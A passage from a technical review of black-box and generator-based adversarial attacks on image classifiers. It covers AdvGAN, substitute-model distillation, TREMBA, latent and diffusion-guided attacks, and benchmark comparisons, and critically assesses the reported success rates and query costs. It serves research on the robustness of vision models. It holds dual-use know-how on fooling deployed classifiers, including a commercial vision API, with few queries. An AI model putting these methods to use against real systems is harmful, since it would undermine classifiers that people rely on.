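$D$ outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that an image is real. The discriminator tries to make this loss as large as possible, and the generator tries to make it as small as possible. If the perturbed images become impossible to tell from real ones, the discriminator can do no better than answer ½ every time, and the loss reaches its minimum of $2\log\tfrac12\approx-1.39$. (In the experiments, Xiao and colleagues replace the logarithms with squared errors, which make training more stable.)

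The hinge loss penalises large perturbations:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{hinge}}=\mathbb E_x\max\big(0,\ \|G(x)\|_2-c\big).$$

The attacker chooses the limit $c$. With $c=2$, a perturbation of length 1.9 costs nothing and one of length 2.5 costs 0.5.

The complete objective is

$$\min_G\max_D\ \mathcal L_{\text{adv}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{GAN}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{hinge}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the relative weights. The GAN loss can't replace the hinge loss, because the discriminator sees one image at a time and never compares it with its original. A generator that turned one handwritten 4 into a quite different but convincing 4 would satisfy the discriminator. The hinge loss keeps the result close to the image that the attacker started with.

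The hinge loss sets only a soft limit on the L2 norm. The experiments also use a hard L-infinity budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues don't explain how they keep the generator's output within that budget, but clipping each value would be the obvious way.

### What the discriminator adds

Xiao and colleagues trained the generator on MNIST with three different objectives and the same budget of 0.3:

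| Objective | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Adversarial loss and the plain L2 norm of the perturbation | 86.2% |
| Adversarial loss and hinge loss | 91.1% |
| Adversarial loss, hinge loss and GAN loss | 98.3% |

The plain norm penalises every perturbation, while the hinge loss penalises only those above the limit. Using the hinge loss instead of the plain norm lowers the failure rate by about five percentage points. Adding the discriminator then lowers it from 8.9% to 1.7%.

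The second improvement is surprising, because the discriminator is there to make the images realistic, and one would expect this extra demand on the generator to lower the success rate. Xiao and colleagues suggest that AdvGAN's examples succeed more often because they are closer to real images, but they don't test this explanation. They also give only one figure for each objective, with no measure of spread, so part of the gain could come from more stable training or better-chosen weights.

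### Where the gradients enter

Let $w$ stand for the generator's weights. By the chain rule, the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to them is

$$\nabla_w\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb E_x\Big[J_w(x)^\top\,\nabla_{x'}\ell_f(x',t)\Big],\qquad x'=x+G(x),$$

where the matrix $J_w(x)$ contains the derivatives of the generator's output with respect to $w$. The other factor is the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to its input, the same quantity that FGSM and PGD follow. PGD uses it to change one image. AdvGAN averages over batches of 128 images and uses the result to change the generator. After enough batches, the generator can produce a useful perturbation for an image it has never processed before.

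*On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) treats the generator as an approximation to an ideal attack function, which returns the most damaging perturbation within an L2 bound for every input. Optimising each image separately should in principle work at least as well as the generator, but it takes much more computation per image.

When $f$ is the target itself, the attacker needs its weights only while training the generator. Xiao and colleagues call this setting "semi-whitebox". It differs from an ordinary white-box attack only after training, when the generator can perturb new images without access to the weights, whereas PGD needs them for every new image.

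### Fitting a substitute, once or repeatedly

Without the target's weights, the attacker can't compute $\nabla_{x'}\ell_f$, so Xiao and colleagues train the generator against a substitute $f'$. They obtain the substitute by distillation, which means training one network to reproduce another's outputs. In static distillation, the attacker does this once, before training the generator:

$$f'=\arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb E_x\,\mathcal H\big(g(x),f(x)\big).$$

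$\mathcal H$ is the cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch between two sets of class probabilities. The attacker can train the substitute without the target's training data, and the experiments used separate images, but the attacker still needs images of the right kind from every class.

Xiao and colleagues don't specify whether the target returns probabilities or only a label. The substitute would learn much more from probabilities, because they also show how close each image is to the decision boundary.

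In static distillation, the substitute is trained to match the target's outputs on ordinary images, but nothing ensures that it also matches them on the perturbed images the generator produces. The generator may well find perturbations that exploit the substitute's mistakes and have no effect on the target.

Dynamic distillation corrects the substitute during the attack. Round $i$ has two steps:

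1. Hold the substitute $f'_{i-1}$ fixed. Train the generator and the discriminator against it with the complete objective, starting from the previous generator $G_{i-1}$. Call the new generator $G_i$.
2. Hold $G_i$ fixed. Send its perturbed images to the target, record the answers, and retrain the substitute on both the original and the perturbed images:

$$f'_i=\arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb E_x\,\mathcal H\big(g(x),f(x)\big)+\mathbb E_x\,\mathcal H\big(g(x+G_i(x)),\,f(x+G_i(x))\big).$$

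Suppose the generator has learned to add a faint stroke that makes the substitute classify a 3 as an 8, while the target still classifies it as a 3. In the second step, the substitute learns to classify the altered image as a 3 too. The stroke then no longer lowers the adversarial loss, so the generator has to learn a different change in the next round. If the stroke also fools the target, the substitute learns the same misclassification and the generator keeps the stroke.

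*On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* describes this alternation as a game between the generator and the network it attacks. The two aren't strict opponents, though, because the substitute only tries to copy the target, including its errors, whereas the classifier in adversarial training tries to classify the perturbed images correctly.

The target contributes only outputs to either form of distillation. Every gradient that reaches the generator comes from the substitute or the discriminator.

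AdvGAN's black-box attack is still a transfer attack as defined earlier, because its perturbations come from a network trained against one model and have to work on another. Xiao and colleagues say that the attack doesn't depend on transferability, but this is true only in the narrow sense that the attacker doesn't have to rely on the two models already agreeing. Each round of queries brings the substitute closer to the target on the perturbed images that the generator produces.

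### Success rates

Xiao and colleagues attacked three small MNIST networks, called A, B and C, and two larger CIFAR-10 networks. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* gives these attack success rates, along with each model's accuracy on unaltered images:

| Target model | Ordinary accuracy | Semi-white-box | Black-box, dynamic | Black-box, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (MNIST) | 99.0% | 97.9% | 93.4% | 30.7% |
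| Model B (MNIST) | 99.2% | 97.1% | 90.1% | 66.6% |
| Model C (MNIST) | 99.1% | 98.3% | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| ResNet-32 (CIFAR-10) | 92.4% | 94.7% | 78.5% | 10.3% |
| Wide ResNet-34 (CIFAR-10) | 95.0% | 99.3% | 81.8% | 13.3% |

The AdvGAN paper summarises its black-box success rates as above 90% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10 with dynamic distillation, compared with 30% and 10% with static distillation. The 30% figure matches only the result for model A. On model C, static distillation already succeeded 87.3% of the time, and the repeated queries used in dynamic distillation added less than seven percentage points.

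The substitute's architecture probably explains much of this variation. Xiao and colleagues gave the substitute the same architecture as model C. When C is the target, that choice is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the attacker knows nothing about the model. Models A and B are fairer tests, and dynamic distillation raised the success rate by 63 points on A and 24 points on B.

On CIFAR-10, static distillation may have achieved almost nothing. The attacks try to make the target model predict a chosen class, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size. If the test set included images that already belonged to the chosen class, about 10% of the attacks would have counted as successes without any perturbation. Xiao and colleagues don't say whether they excluded such images.

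Dynamic distillation comes within 4 to 7 points of the semi-white-box attack on MNIST but falls 16 to 18 points short on CIFAR-10. Getting the two models to agree is presumably harder on colour photographs than on digits. *NODE-AdvGAN* (2024), which proposes a successor, reports that AdvGAN's perturbations transfer poorly and are often larger than they should be.

### Large photographs

To test AdvGAN at higher resolution, Xiao and colleagues ran its semi-white-box version against Inception-v3 on 100 images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. Each image had a randomly chosen wrong class as its target, and every attack succeeded within an L-infinity limit of 0.01, or about 2.5 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

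Fifty online workers saw pairs of original and AdvGAN images for two seconds each and chose the one that looked more realistic. They chose the adversarial image in 49.4% of 500 comparisons, about as often as they would by guessing. However, the perturbation budget was so small that most perturbations would be hard to see, including ones made without a discriminator. The study didn't test images made without one, so it doesn't show that the discriminator made the images more realistic.

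The 100% success rate has also proved hard to reproduce. An independent implementation by Karantonis (2020), *Adversarial Attacks with AdvGAN and AdvRaLSGAN*, reduced Inception-v3's accuracy from about 95% to 70%, whereas the original result implies 0%. He suspects that Xiao and colleagues trained the generator on additional ImageNet photographs, or trained the classifier from scratch on the competition images. His code is a personal project without peer review, so the difference may also come from his own implementation.

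### The MNIST challenge and the 92.76% figure

Xiao and colleagues write in their abstract that AdvGAN "placed the first with 92.76% accuracy" in a public black-box challenge. This figure is the attacked model's remaining accuracy, not the attack's success rate. The model misclassified 7.24% of the images, or 724 out of 10,000, including any it would have misclassified without the attack.

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *mnist challenge*, trained a network to resist attacks of up to 0.3 per pixel. They published its architecture and training code but kept the weights secret. Contestants submitted perturbed versions of all 10,000 MNIST test images, and the entry that reduced the network's accuracy the most won. The runner-up, Florian Tramèr, ran PGD on three adversarially trained copies of the network and reduced the original's accuracy to 93.54%. AdvGAN won by reducing it to 92.76%,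 a difference of 78 images.

The contest was a poor test of dynamic distillation, which needs many rounds of queries, because contestants received the model's predictions only after submitting a complete file. However, they could use the published code to train a close copy of the target, a much better starting point than most black-box attackers have. Xiao and colleagues don't describe how they obtained the substitute for their entry.

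After the organisers released the weights in October 2017, they could test white-box attacks on the same network. A single 100-step run of PGD reduced its accuracy to 92.52%, only slightly lower than AdvGAN had without the weights. With 50 random restarts, PGD reduced it to 89.62%. AdvGAN's black-box result was therefore respectable for the time, given that the network resisted nearly all attacks.

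Karantonis's version left the same network with 98.12% accuracy. He attributes much of the gap to leaving out distillation. That may be right, but his version was also weak against an ordinary MNIST model, which still classified 85.49% of the images correctly.

Xiao and colleagues report that the semi-white-box attack reduces accuracy on the challenge's public model to 88.93%, compared with 93.66% for PGD and 91.69% for an optimisation-based attack. PGD's result depends heavily on how much computation it gets, as the effect of restarts on the secret network shows, so AdvGAN's lower figure doesn't mean that a generator is stronger than attacking each image separately.

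### Adversarially trained models

Xiao and colleagues also tested models trained with three forms of adversarial training. The simplest trains on FGSM examples. Ensemble adversarial training adds FGSM examples computed on other networks, and iterative adversarial training uses PGD. The table shows the black-box success rates against MNIST model B and the CIFAR-10 ResNet. "Optimisation" is an attack that, like Carlini-Wagner, optimises each image separately.

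| Dataset | Adversarial training | FGSM | Optimisation | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 3.1% | 3.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST | Ensemble | 2.5% | 3.4% | 10.3% |
| MNIST | Iterative | 2.4% | 2.5% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 13.58% | 10.8% | 15.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 10.49% | 9.6% | 12.47% |
| CIFAR-10 | Iterative | 22.96% | 21.70% | 24.28% |

All of these rates are low, but they don't measure how robust the defended models are, because the attacker didn't know about the defence. Xiao and colleagues computed the perturbations for the undefended model and then sent them to the defended one. An attacker who trained the generator against the defended model, or against a substitute fitted to it, might do considerably better.

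AdvGAN's lead is also less impressive than it looks. AdvGAN used a substitute model trained on the target's outputs, while FGSM and the optimisation attack used a different network and made no queries to the target. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the lead comes from the generator and how much from the queries.

The unusually high rates in the last row may reflect mistakes that the defended models would also make on unaltered photographs. Iterative adversarial training often lowers accuracy on such photographs, and Xiao and colleagues don't report that accuracy for the defended models.

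The semi-white-box attack gives similar results under the same conditions. Its success rates range from 5.6% to 18.7% on the defended MNIST models and from 13.94% to 29.47% on the CIFAR-10 models. It has a higher success rate than both other attacks in 14 of 15 comparisons. The exception is model B with iterative training, where FGSM reaches 9.0% and the semi-white-box attack 6.6%.

Against the defended versions of model B, the black-box attack succeeded more often than the semi-white-box attack (10.3% to 12.2% versus 5.8% to 7.2%), so access to the undefended model's exact weights apparently didn't help here. A generator trained on those weights may learn to exploit weaknesses that disappear when the model is retrained, while one trained on a changing substitute has to exploit more general weaknesses. This explanation is at best partial, however, because the CIFAR-10 ResNet shows the opposite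 pattern.

### The cost of training and the break-even point

Once trained, the generator is extremely fast. Xiao and colleagues report these times for 1,000 adversarial examples:

| Attack | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| AdvGAN | under 0.01 seconds |
| FGSM | 0.06 seconds |
| Optimisation | over 3 hours |

AdvGAN can be faster than FGSM because it needs only a forward pass through the generator, whereas FGSM needs a forward and a backward pass through the classifier. AdvGAN also sends no queries to the target before sending the adversarial example.

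The times exclude training, and Xiao and colleagues don't report how many queries the black-box version needs for training, but we can estimate the number roughly from the procedure. With $N$ training images and $T$ rounds of dynamic distillation, the attacker queries the target once with each original image and once per round with each image's perturbed version, for a total of $N(T+1)$ queries. If $N$ were 10,000 and $T$ were 100, that would be 1.01 million queries, compared with 10,000 for static distillation.

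A million queries is in line with related work. *A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks* (2024) allows every method in its comparison that many queries for training. The large number of queries has long been a known drawback of substitute models. According to *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack by Active Learning* (2018), the number of queries in the original substitute-model attack grows almost exponentially with the number of training rounds.

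Whether the investment pays off depends on how many images the attacker wants to change. If training takes $Q$ queries and a direct attack takes $q$ queries per image, the two cost the same after

$$n=\frac{Q}{q}$$

images. With assumed figures of 1,000,000 training queries and 10,000 queries per image, $n$ is 100. For a single image, training a generator would be 100 times as expensive as attacking directly. For 10,000 images, it would be 100 times cheaper.

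The figure of 10,000 queries suits an older label-only attack. If the direct attack needs fewer queries per image, training a substitute saves queries only over a much larger number of images. The Square Attack needed an average of 147 queries on a CIFAR-10 model when any wrong label counted as success. At that rate, a substitute trained with a million queries saves queries only after about 6,800 images.

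Published query counts support this. *DST* (2022) compares several attacks on an example model hosted on Microsoft's Azure service. The methods that trained a substitute used 9 to 30 million queries, while the Boundary Attack used 702 per image at a similar perturbation size and succeeded more often (99.32%, against 95.02% for the best substitute). The Boundary Attack could attack about 12,800 images before using as many queries as the substitute that needed the fewest. These substitutes were trained without any real images, though, so they probably needed more queries than AdvGAN's.

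Failures raise the number of images the attacker needs. If 80% of the generated examples work, the attacker needs 125 images to get 100 successes. A direct attacker can usually make more queries when an image fails, but a trained generator always returns the same perturbation for that image.

*AI-GAN* points out that AdvGAN fixes the target class during training. An attacker who wants to reach any of ten classes therefore needs ten generators. If each generator needed a million queries of its own, the break-even point in the first example would rise from 100 images to 1,000. The real increase would probably be smaller, because the generators could share the target model's outputs for the original images and perhaps a single substitute model.

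## Later attacks built on generative models

With AdvGAN, the attacker has no second attempt if the perturbation fails. In TREMBA, a later attack, a generator produces the perturbation from a compressed code, which the attacker adjusts by querying the target. Another attack uses a generative substitute to produce whole images of every class, close to the target's decision boundaries, and the attacker picks one that resembles the original. The most recent attacks edit the original with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, and use the target's answers to guide the edit.

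### TREMBA: a trained generator, then a search

Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, split the generator into two networks. An encoder $E$ compresses the image into a shorter list of numbers, the latent vector $z=E(x)$. A decoder $D$ turns this vector into a perturbation:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\tanh(D(z)).$$

The tanh keeps the perturbation within the L-infinity budget $\varepsilon$. The attack has two stages.

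1. Train the encoder and decoder to fool one or more substitute models, using the substitutes' gradients. The loss is the Carlini-Wagner term with a very large $\kappa$ of 200, which demands confident mistakes.
2. Keep the decoder as it is, start from $z=E(x)$ and run NES on $z$ instead of on the pixels. Each step draws 20 random variations of $z$, decodes them, sends the 20 perturbed images to the target and moves $z$ in the direction that lowers the loss.

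The first stage of TREMBA alone yields a network that outputs perturbations directly, much like AdvGAN but without a discriminator or any queries to the target. The second stage needs the target's scores but not its gradients. *Back in Black* therefore describes TREMBA as a combination of a transfer attack and a query attack.

### Why 1,568 numbers are easier to search than 150,528

For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, TREMBA's latent vector has 8 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 numbers, while the image has 150,528. By the $\sqrt{B/d}$ rule for scores, a gradient estimate from 20 random directions has a cosine of 0.012 with the true gradient in pixel space and 0.113 in the latent space. An attacker working on pixels would need 1,920 directions to reach a cosine of 0.113.

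A smaller search space helps only if it contains useful directions, as with the pixel blocks in label-only attacks. TREMBA's first stage is meant to provide these directions by training the decoder to produce patterns that fool several networks. In an attack meant to make models classify images as tench, a kind of fish, the perturbations looked like fish scales.

An older attack, AutoZOOM, also searches a latent space, but its autoencoder only learns to reproduce images. AutoZOOM succeeded on 94.2% of images in an untargeted test on VGG-19. When Huang and Zhang shrank its latent space to 512 dimensions, its success rate fell to 64.4%, so fewer dimensions alone can't explain TREMBA's results.

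The generator was trained on 49,000 ImageNet photographs, with VGG-16, ResNet-18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet as substitute models, and tested on other models. The table gives success rates and mean query counts for the "tench" attack, with an L-infinity budget of about 8/255 and a limit of 50,000 queries. Trans-P-RGF uses the same substitutes, but it uses their gradients to guide a search over pixels.

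| Target model | NES | Trans-P-RGF | TREMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 94.9% / 12,283 | 98.1% / 2,262 | 98.5% / 853 |
| ResNet-34 | 93.9% / 14,418 | 93.6% / 6,309 | 96.4% / 1,206 |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.7% / 12,538 | 94.7% / 7,263 | 98.5% / 1,124 |
| MobileNetV2 | 97.8% / 10,276 | 91.6% / 10,048 | 99.2% / 1,210 |

These mean query counts penalize attacks that succeed less often than the best one by counting the shortfall as images that used all 50,000 queries. The penalty accounts for about 3,800 of Trans-P-RGF's 10,048 queries on MobileNetV2. TREMBA's lead is still large without the penalty, and the lead holds on two networks from families that weren't among the substitutes.

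When any wrong label counted as success, TREMBA needed 61 to 183 queries on average, or 8 to 27 with a perturbation limit of 0.05. Since one NES step takes 20 queries, a mean of 8 is possible only if most images fool the target on the first query. So TREMBA is mostly a transfer attack in the easy cases, and the latent search matters for the harder ones.

Training takes the most computation, because each target class needs its own generator. Huang and Zhang also attacked Google Cloud Vision, where TREMBA succeeded on nine of ten images with a mean of 8 queries, and NES on seven with a mean of 245. Ten images are too few to say much about the success rates, but the difference in queries is large.

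### What the generator can't produce

A decoder with 1,568 inputs can produce at most a 1,568-dimensional surface of perturbations in a 150,528-dimensional space. Adversarial examples also exist away from this surface, but an attack that searches only through the decoder cannot find them, however many times it queries the target. If the decoder were linear and its directions random, it could typically reproduce only about a tenth of the length of a given perturbation. Training the decoder on substitute models makes it more likely to produce perturbations that work on the target, but it may still be unable to produce the nearest adversarial examples for a target with unusual weaknesses.

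The limitation is more serious when the generator produces the whole image. Na, Ji and Kim's Latent-HSJA (2022) runs HopSkipJump in the latent space of StyleGAN2, a GAN that can generate realistic faces. The attacker first looks for a latent vector that reproduces the original image. The search starts from an image of another class and moves towards that vector, using only the target's labels. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that Latent-HSJA completes targeted attacks in under 20,000 queries. But StyleGAN2 can't reproduce most photographs exactly, so even a perfect search would end at an approximation of the original.

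Their comparison on a face-identification network is consistent with such a ceiling. The figures are similarity to the original, where 1 means identical:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump on pixels | 0.569 | 0.728 | 0.821 |
| Latent-HSJA | 0.719 | 0.797 | 0.811 |

The latent search is well ahead at first, then almost stops improving, and the pixel search overtakes it. Another measure, LPIPS, compares the features a neural network extracts from two images. It is 0 for identical images and tends to agree with human judgements of similarity. On LPIPS, Latent-HSJA still leads slightly at 10,000 queries (0.053 against 0.067).

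### A generative substitute

GSBA, the attack in *A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks*, replaces the usual substitute classifier with a generator $G(z,y)$ that takes random noise $z$ and a class $y$ and returns an image of that class. The generator is trained to produce images that look real, lie near a decision boundary and together cover the boundaries with all the other classes. GSBA queries the target only during this training. It still needs an ordinary substitute classifier, distilled from the target's answers, to supply the gradients for training the generator.

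To attack an image $x$, GSBA looks for the noise that brings each wrong class closest to it:

$$z_y=\arg\min_z\|G(z,y)-x\| .$$

It then picks the closest of these images, or the one from the target class in a targeted attack, and counts the attempt as a failure if that image lies outside the norm budget.

Against five CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, GSBA's untargeted attacks succeeded on 88.8% to 99.7% of images and its targeted attacks on 53.5% to 64.3%. Hiding the target's scores made little difference in most cases. On VGG-16, untargeted GSBA succeeded on 92.3% of images, compared with 73.9% for PGD run on an ordinary substitute model trained with images from the same generator.

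The idea is interesting, but the evidence for it is weak and these results are hard to judge. The paper's main text gives neither the norm budget nor any other measure of similarity, although the results depend heavily on how closely a GAN can imitate a photograph it has never processed. The paper also says that GSBA needs one step where PGD needs about 250, but that step includes a separate minimisation for every wrong class, which means 99 on CIFAR-100. Two of its tables report identical PGD results for different pairs of target networks, so at least one of them must be wrong.

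### Keeping the original photograph

Khine and colleagues avoid the reconstruction problem with a simple change. Their label-only attack, LGC, takes an existing autoencoder and sends the target the image

$$x'=x+G(z)-G(z_s),\qquad z_s=E(x),$$

clipped to valid pixel values. If $z=z_s$, the two decoded images cancel and $x'$ is exactly the original, however blurry the autoencoder's reconstruction is. LGC then looks for an adversarial $z$ close to $z_s$ with the semicircular search from CGBA.

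Khine and colleagues say that this construction also expands the search from $k$ dimensions, the length of $z$, to as many as $2k$. Their theorem covers the set of all differences between two decoded images, but in an attack on one photograph, $G(z_s)$ is fixed. The available perturbations are then the decoder's surface shifted by a constant, which still has at most $k$ dimensions. The benefit comes from shifting the surface so that it passes through the original photograph.

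The LGC experiments used networks for ImageNet and for Places365, a collection of scene photographs, with 200 images or pairs of images per network. The table gives the mean L2 distance, SSIM and LPIPS on ImageNet after 10,000 queries. SSIM compares local structure and is 1 for identical images.

| Target model and goal | HopSkipJump | CGBA | LGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, any wrong label | 4.7 / 0.936 / 0.082 | 9.5 / 0.892 / 0.147 | 2.4 / 0.997 / 0.015 |
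| ResNet-50, chosen label | 21.6 / 0.726 / 0.290 | 77.9 / 0.326 / 0.651 | 12.8 / 0.960 / 0.075 |
| ViT, any wrong label | 4.6 / 0.940 / 0.081 | 1.7 / 0.993 / 0.019 | 3.1 / 0.996 / 0.010 |
| ViT, chosen label | 10.7 / 0.847 / 0.172 | 13.7 / 0.841 / 0.210 | 6.3 / 0.988 / 0.029 |

LGC's advantage is greatest early in the attack. After 1,000 queries on ResNet-50, with any wrong label allowed, its mean L2 distance was 7.3, compared with 29.0 for HopSkipJump.

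On the ViT network, the decoder's limited range seems to hurt LGC when any wrong label counts. CGBA, which searches the pixels, ended closer to the original image than LGC did. Between 5,000 and 10,000 queries, CGBA reduced its distance from the original by 42% and LGC by only 20%, which would make sense if the nearest adversarial examples lay outside the decoder's range. When the attack had to produce a chosen label, LGC was still well ahead after 10,000 queries.

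The CGBA results on ResNet-50 look suspiciously poor. Xu and colleagues found that its variant CGBA-H clearly outperformed HopSkipJump in targeted attacks on Inception-v4, but in this test CGBA-H's perturbation was still 50.4 when HopSkipJump's had reached 21.6. The claimed sixfold reduction in perturbation size therefore probably overstates the progress, and the reduction compared with HopSkipJump is 1.7-fold.

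Khine and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the altered image stayed similar enough to the original, instead of limiting the perturbation's norm. An untargeted attack had to reach an SSIM of at least 0.99 or, in a separate test, an LPIPS of at most 0.05. The limits for targeted attacks were much looser, at 0.75 and 0.3. The researchers report that LGC succeeds in nearly 100% of targeted attacks under the SSIM limit, while HopSkipJump and CGBA "fail entirely". That can't be true for every network and budget, because HopSkipJump's average SSIM on the ViT network was 0.847, above the 0.75 limit.

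It is also unclear what access a targeted LGC attack needs. The attack encodes an image of the target class as its starting point. If the result doesn't belong to that class, LGC adjusts it with up to 50 gradient steps on a classifier's loss, but Khine and colleagues don't say which classifier. If it is the model under attack, the attack isn't label-only in those cases, and if it is a substitute, the attacker also needs that substitute model.

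### Steering a diffusion model with scores

A diffusion model creates an image by starting from noise and removing it in small steps, usually guided by a text prompt. It can also edit a photograph by adding some noise and removing it again. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) inserts a score-based attack between the steps of Stable Diffusion 2.0, which works on a compressed version of the image.

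1. Run the last 5 of the model's 20 denoising steps in reverse, which turns the original into a partly noisy latent image.
2. Attack this latent image with up to $Q$ queries, sending decoded versions to the target. Each attack may change every latent value by at most 0.1.
3. Remove some noise, with the original class as the prompt, and attack again. Repeat until all five steps are done.

Denoising pulls the image back towards a natural picture of the original class, while the target's scores push it towards an error. With six attacks in all, $Q=60$ allows 360 queries per image and $Q=120$ allows 720. The diffusion model supplies no gradient of the target, and the attack needs no substitute model.

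ZOsignSGD did best of six score-based methods. It estimates the gradient from random probes, much as NES does, and keeps only the sign of each component. After 720 queries, Square left 24.1% of images correctly classified, compared with 12.1% for ZOsignSGD. Square's uniform patches probably lose their advantage when the attack applies them to latent values instead of colours.

Two additions use the prompt. One also steers the denoising towards the class the target currently ranks second, which takes one query per step. The other uses up to 61 queries per step to search for a small change to the prompt's numerical representation that helps the attack. The table shows averages over eleven ImageNet networks and 1,000 images. FID compares the statistics of a set of images with those of a reference set, and lower is better.

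| Attack | Queries | Accuracy left | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89.4% | – | – | 57.8 |
| APA-GC, a transfer attack | 0 | 17.7% | 0.667 | 0.220 | 72.0 |
| ZOsignSGD | 360 | 21.3% | 0.684 | 0.108 | 59.4 |
| ZOsignSGD | 720 | 12.1% | 0.685 | 0.107 | 59.6 |
| ZOsignSGD with prompt search | 665 | 15.4% | 0.683 | 0.111 | 60.1 |
| ZOsignSGD steered to second choice | 725 | 6.1% | 0.640 | 0.164 | 67.4 |

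If the attack corrected none of the networks' mistakes, 12.1% remaining accuracy means it succeeded on about 86% of the images they had classified correctly. It beats the best transfer attack, but the transfer attack sent no queries. Chen, Cheng and colleagues don't compare their attack with a score-based attack on pixels, a comparison that would show what the diffusion model adds.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues compare their attack with a version of Latent-HSJA adapted to the same diffusion model, using ResNet-50 as the target. Oddly, Latent-HSJA became less successful with more queries, as ResNet-50's accuracy under attack rose from 37.9% after 360 queries to 45.2% after 7,200. Latent-HSJA's final images lie very close to the decision boundary, and many returned to the original class when the team saved them as 8-bit files.

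### Unrestricted adversarial examples

The diffusion attack limits changes to the latent image but not to the final pixels. Its typical change, calculated from the reported pixel error, is about 17 steps out of 255 per pixel value. An L-infinity budget of 0.05 would not allow a change that large to any value. Much of the change comes from passing the image through the diffusion model, since even the weakest of the six methods, which left accuracy at 79.6%, typically changed each value by about 15 steps.

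Researchers call such images unrestricted adversarial examples. They have no norm budget, and must instead look natural and keep their true class. If $o(x')$ is the class a person would assign to the altered image, the attack succeeds when

$$f(x')\neq o(x').$$

In a norm-bounded attack, the budget replaces this human judgement. A change of 8/255 doesn't turn a cat into a dog, so it is enough to check that the model no longer classifies the image as a cat. Without a budget, an attacker could substitute an ordinary photograph of a dog, and the check would count it as a success even though the model had made no mistake.

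For this reason, the diffusion attack's 86% can't be compared with the Square Attack's 99.6% on Inception-v3 at a budget of 0.05. The two attacks may change images in different ways, and the 86% may include images whose true class has changed. If an attack reports 90% success but the true class has changed in a fifth of its successful images, its actual success rate is 72%.

The usual image metrics don't establish whether an altered image still shows the same kind of object as the original. FID doesn't compare each altered image with its original, so it would hardly penalise a convincing picture of the wrong animal. SSIM and LPIPS make that comparison, but no particular value of either marks the point where an image no longer shows a cat. A harmless change of texture can worsen these scores more than a small change to the one feature that distinguishes two breeds of dog.

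Chen, Cheng and colleagues also show examples and judge that most keep the object, its pose and the background. They warn that steering towards the second-choice class can introduce features of that class. Some of the drop in accuracy from 12.1% to 6.1% may therefore come from images that now partly show the class the model predicts.

Neither Chen, Cheng and colleagues nor Khine and colleagues ran a study with people. The AdvGAN study did, but its participants chose which of two images looked more realistic and were not asked what the images showed. In a proper test, people would see each altered image without the original and name its class, and only images that most of them still assigned to the original class would count. Until someone runs that test on the diffusion attack, its 86% figure is best read as an upper limit.

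## Query-based, transfer and gradient-based attacks compared on image classifiers

The results so far come from studies with different networks, norm budgets and query limits, so it is often impossible to tell which of two attacks is stronger. Two benchmarks compare many attacks under common rules. Black-box attacks do very well in the larger one, which mostly uses ordinary classifiers, and badly in the other, which focuses on adversarially trained classifiers.

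### Fifty-nine attacks under common rules

The 2025 version of *BlackboxBench* contains 29 query-based attacks (13 label-only and 16 score-based) and 30 transfer attacks. Zheng and colleagues ran 14,950 evaluations, nearly nine in ten of them on transfer attacks. Each evaluation tests one attack on one target model, with one norm and one goal, over a whole set of images.

The images are the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In the main comparison, a perturbation could change each pixel value by up to 0.03 (nearly 8 steps out of 255) or have an L2 norm of up to 3. Both limits were twice as large for transfer attacks that had to produce a chosen label. Query attacks could make up to 10,000 queries per image to cause any wrong label and up to 100,000 to produce a chosen one. The measures are the success rate and, for successful attacks only, the mean and median number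 of queries.

A thousand images seem to be enough to measure an attack's average performance. When Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets with one image from each ImageNet class, the average results barely changed between sets. Results for individual images varied far more, and on some images, every attack failed or needed a large number of queries. Plots of the decision boundary suggest that these images lie unusually far from it.

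The paper plots most of the success rates and query counts and puts the full tables on an online leaderboard, but the order of the attacks is clear. CISA, which first attacks a substitute and then refines the result with labels from the target, beat all other label-only attacks for both norms and both goals. RayS was the best label-only attack that uses random search. Among score-based attacks, MCG came first and PRGF was close behind, and both use substitutes. Square was the best random search attack in this group, and SignHunter was the best that estimates gradients from queries alone.

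With the L-infinity norm, RayS and SignFlip, another label-only attack that searches over signs, found small perturbations after few queries, while those from OPT and Sign-OPT were still large after many queries. The comparison is a little unfair to OPT and Sign-OPT, which look for the smallest perturbation in the L2 norm. Zheng and colleagues ran most attacks with both norms, even those designed for only one.

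### Why the best query attacks borrow gradients

CISA, MCG and PRGF all take gradients from a substitute model that the attacker owns. PRGF biases its random probes towards the substitute's gradient. MCG trains a generator on substitute models, adapts both the generator and a substitute to the target's earlier outputs, and combines the result with an ordinary query-based attack.

A substitute model gives an attacker a direction without querying the target, whereas an attacker who sees only the target's scores uses most of the queries to find one. Zheng and colleagues traced NES and white-box PGD on the same images and reached a similar explanation, that PGD computes its direction while NES has to estimate it.

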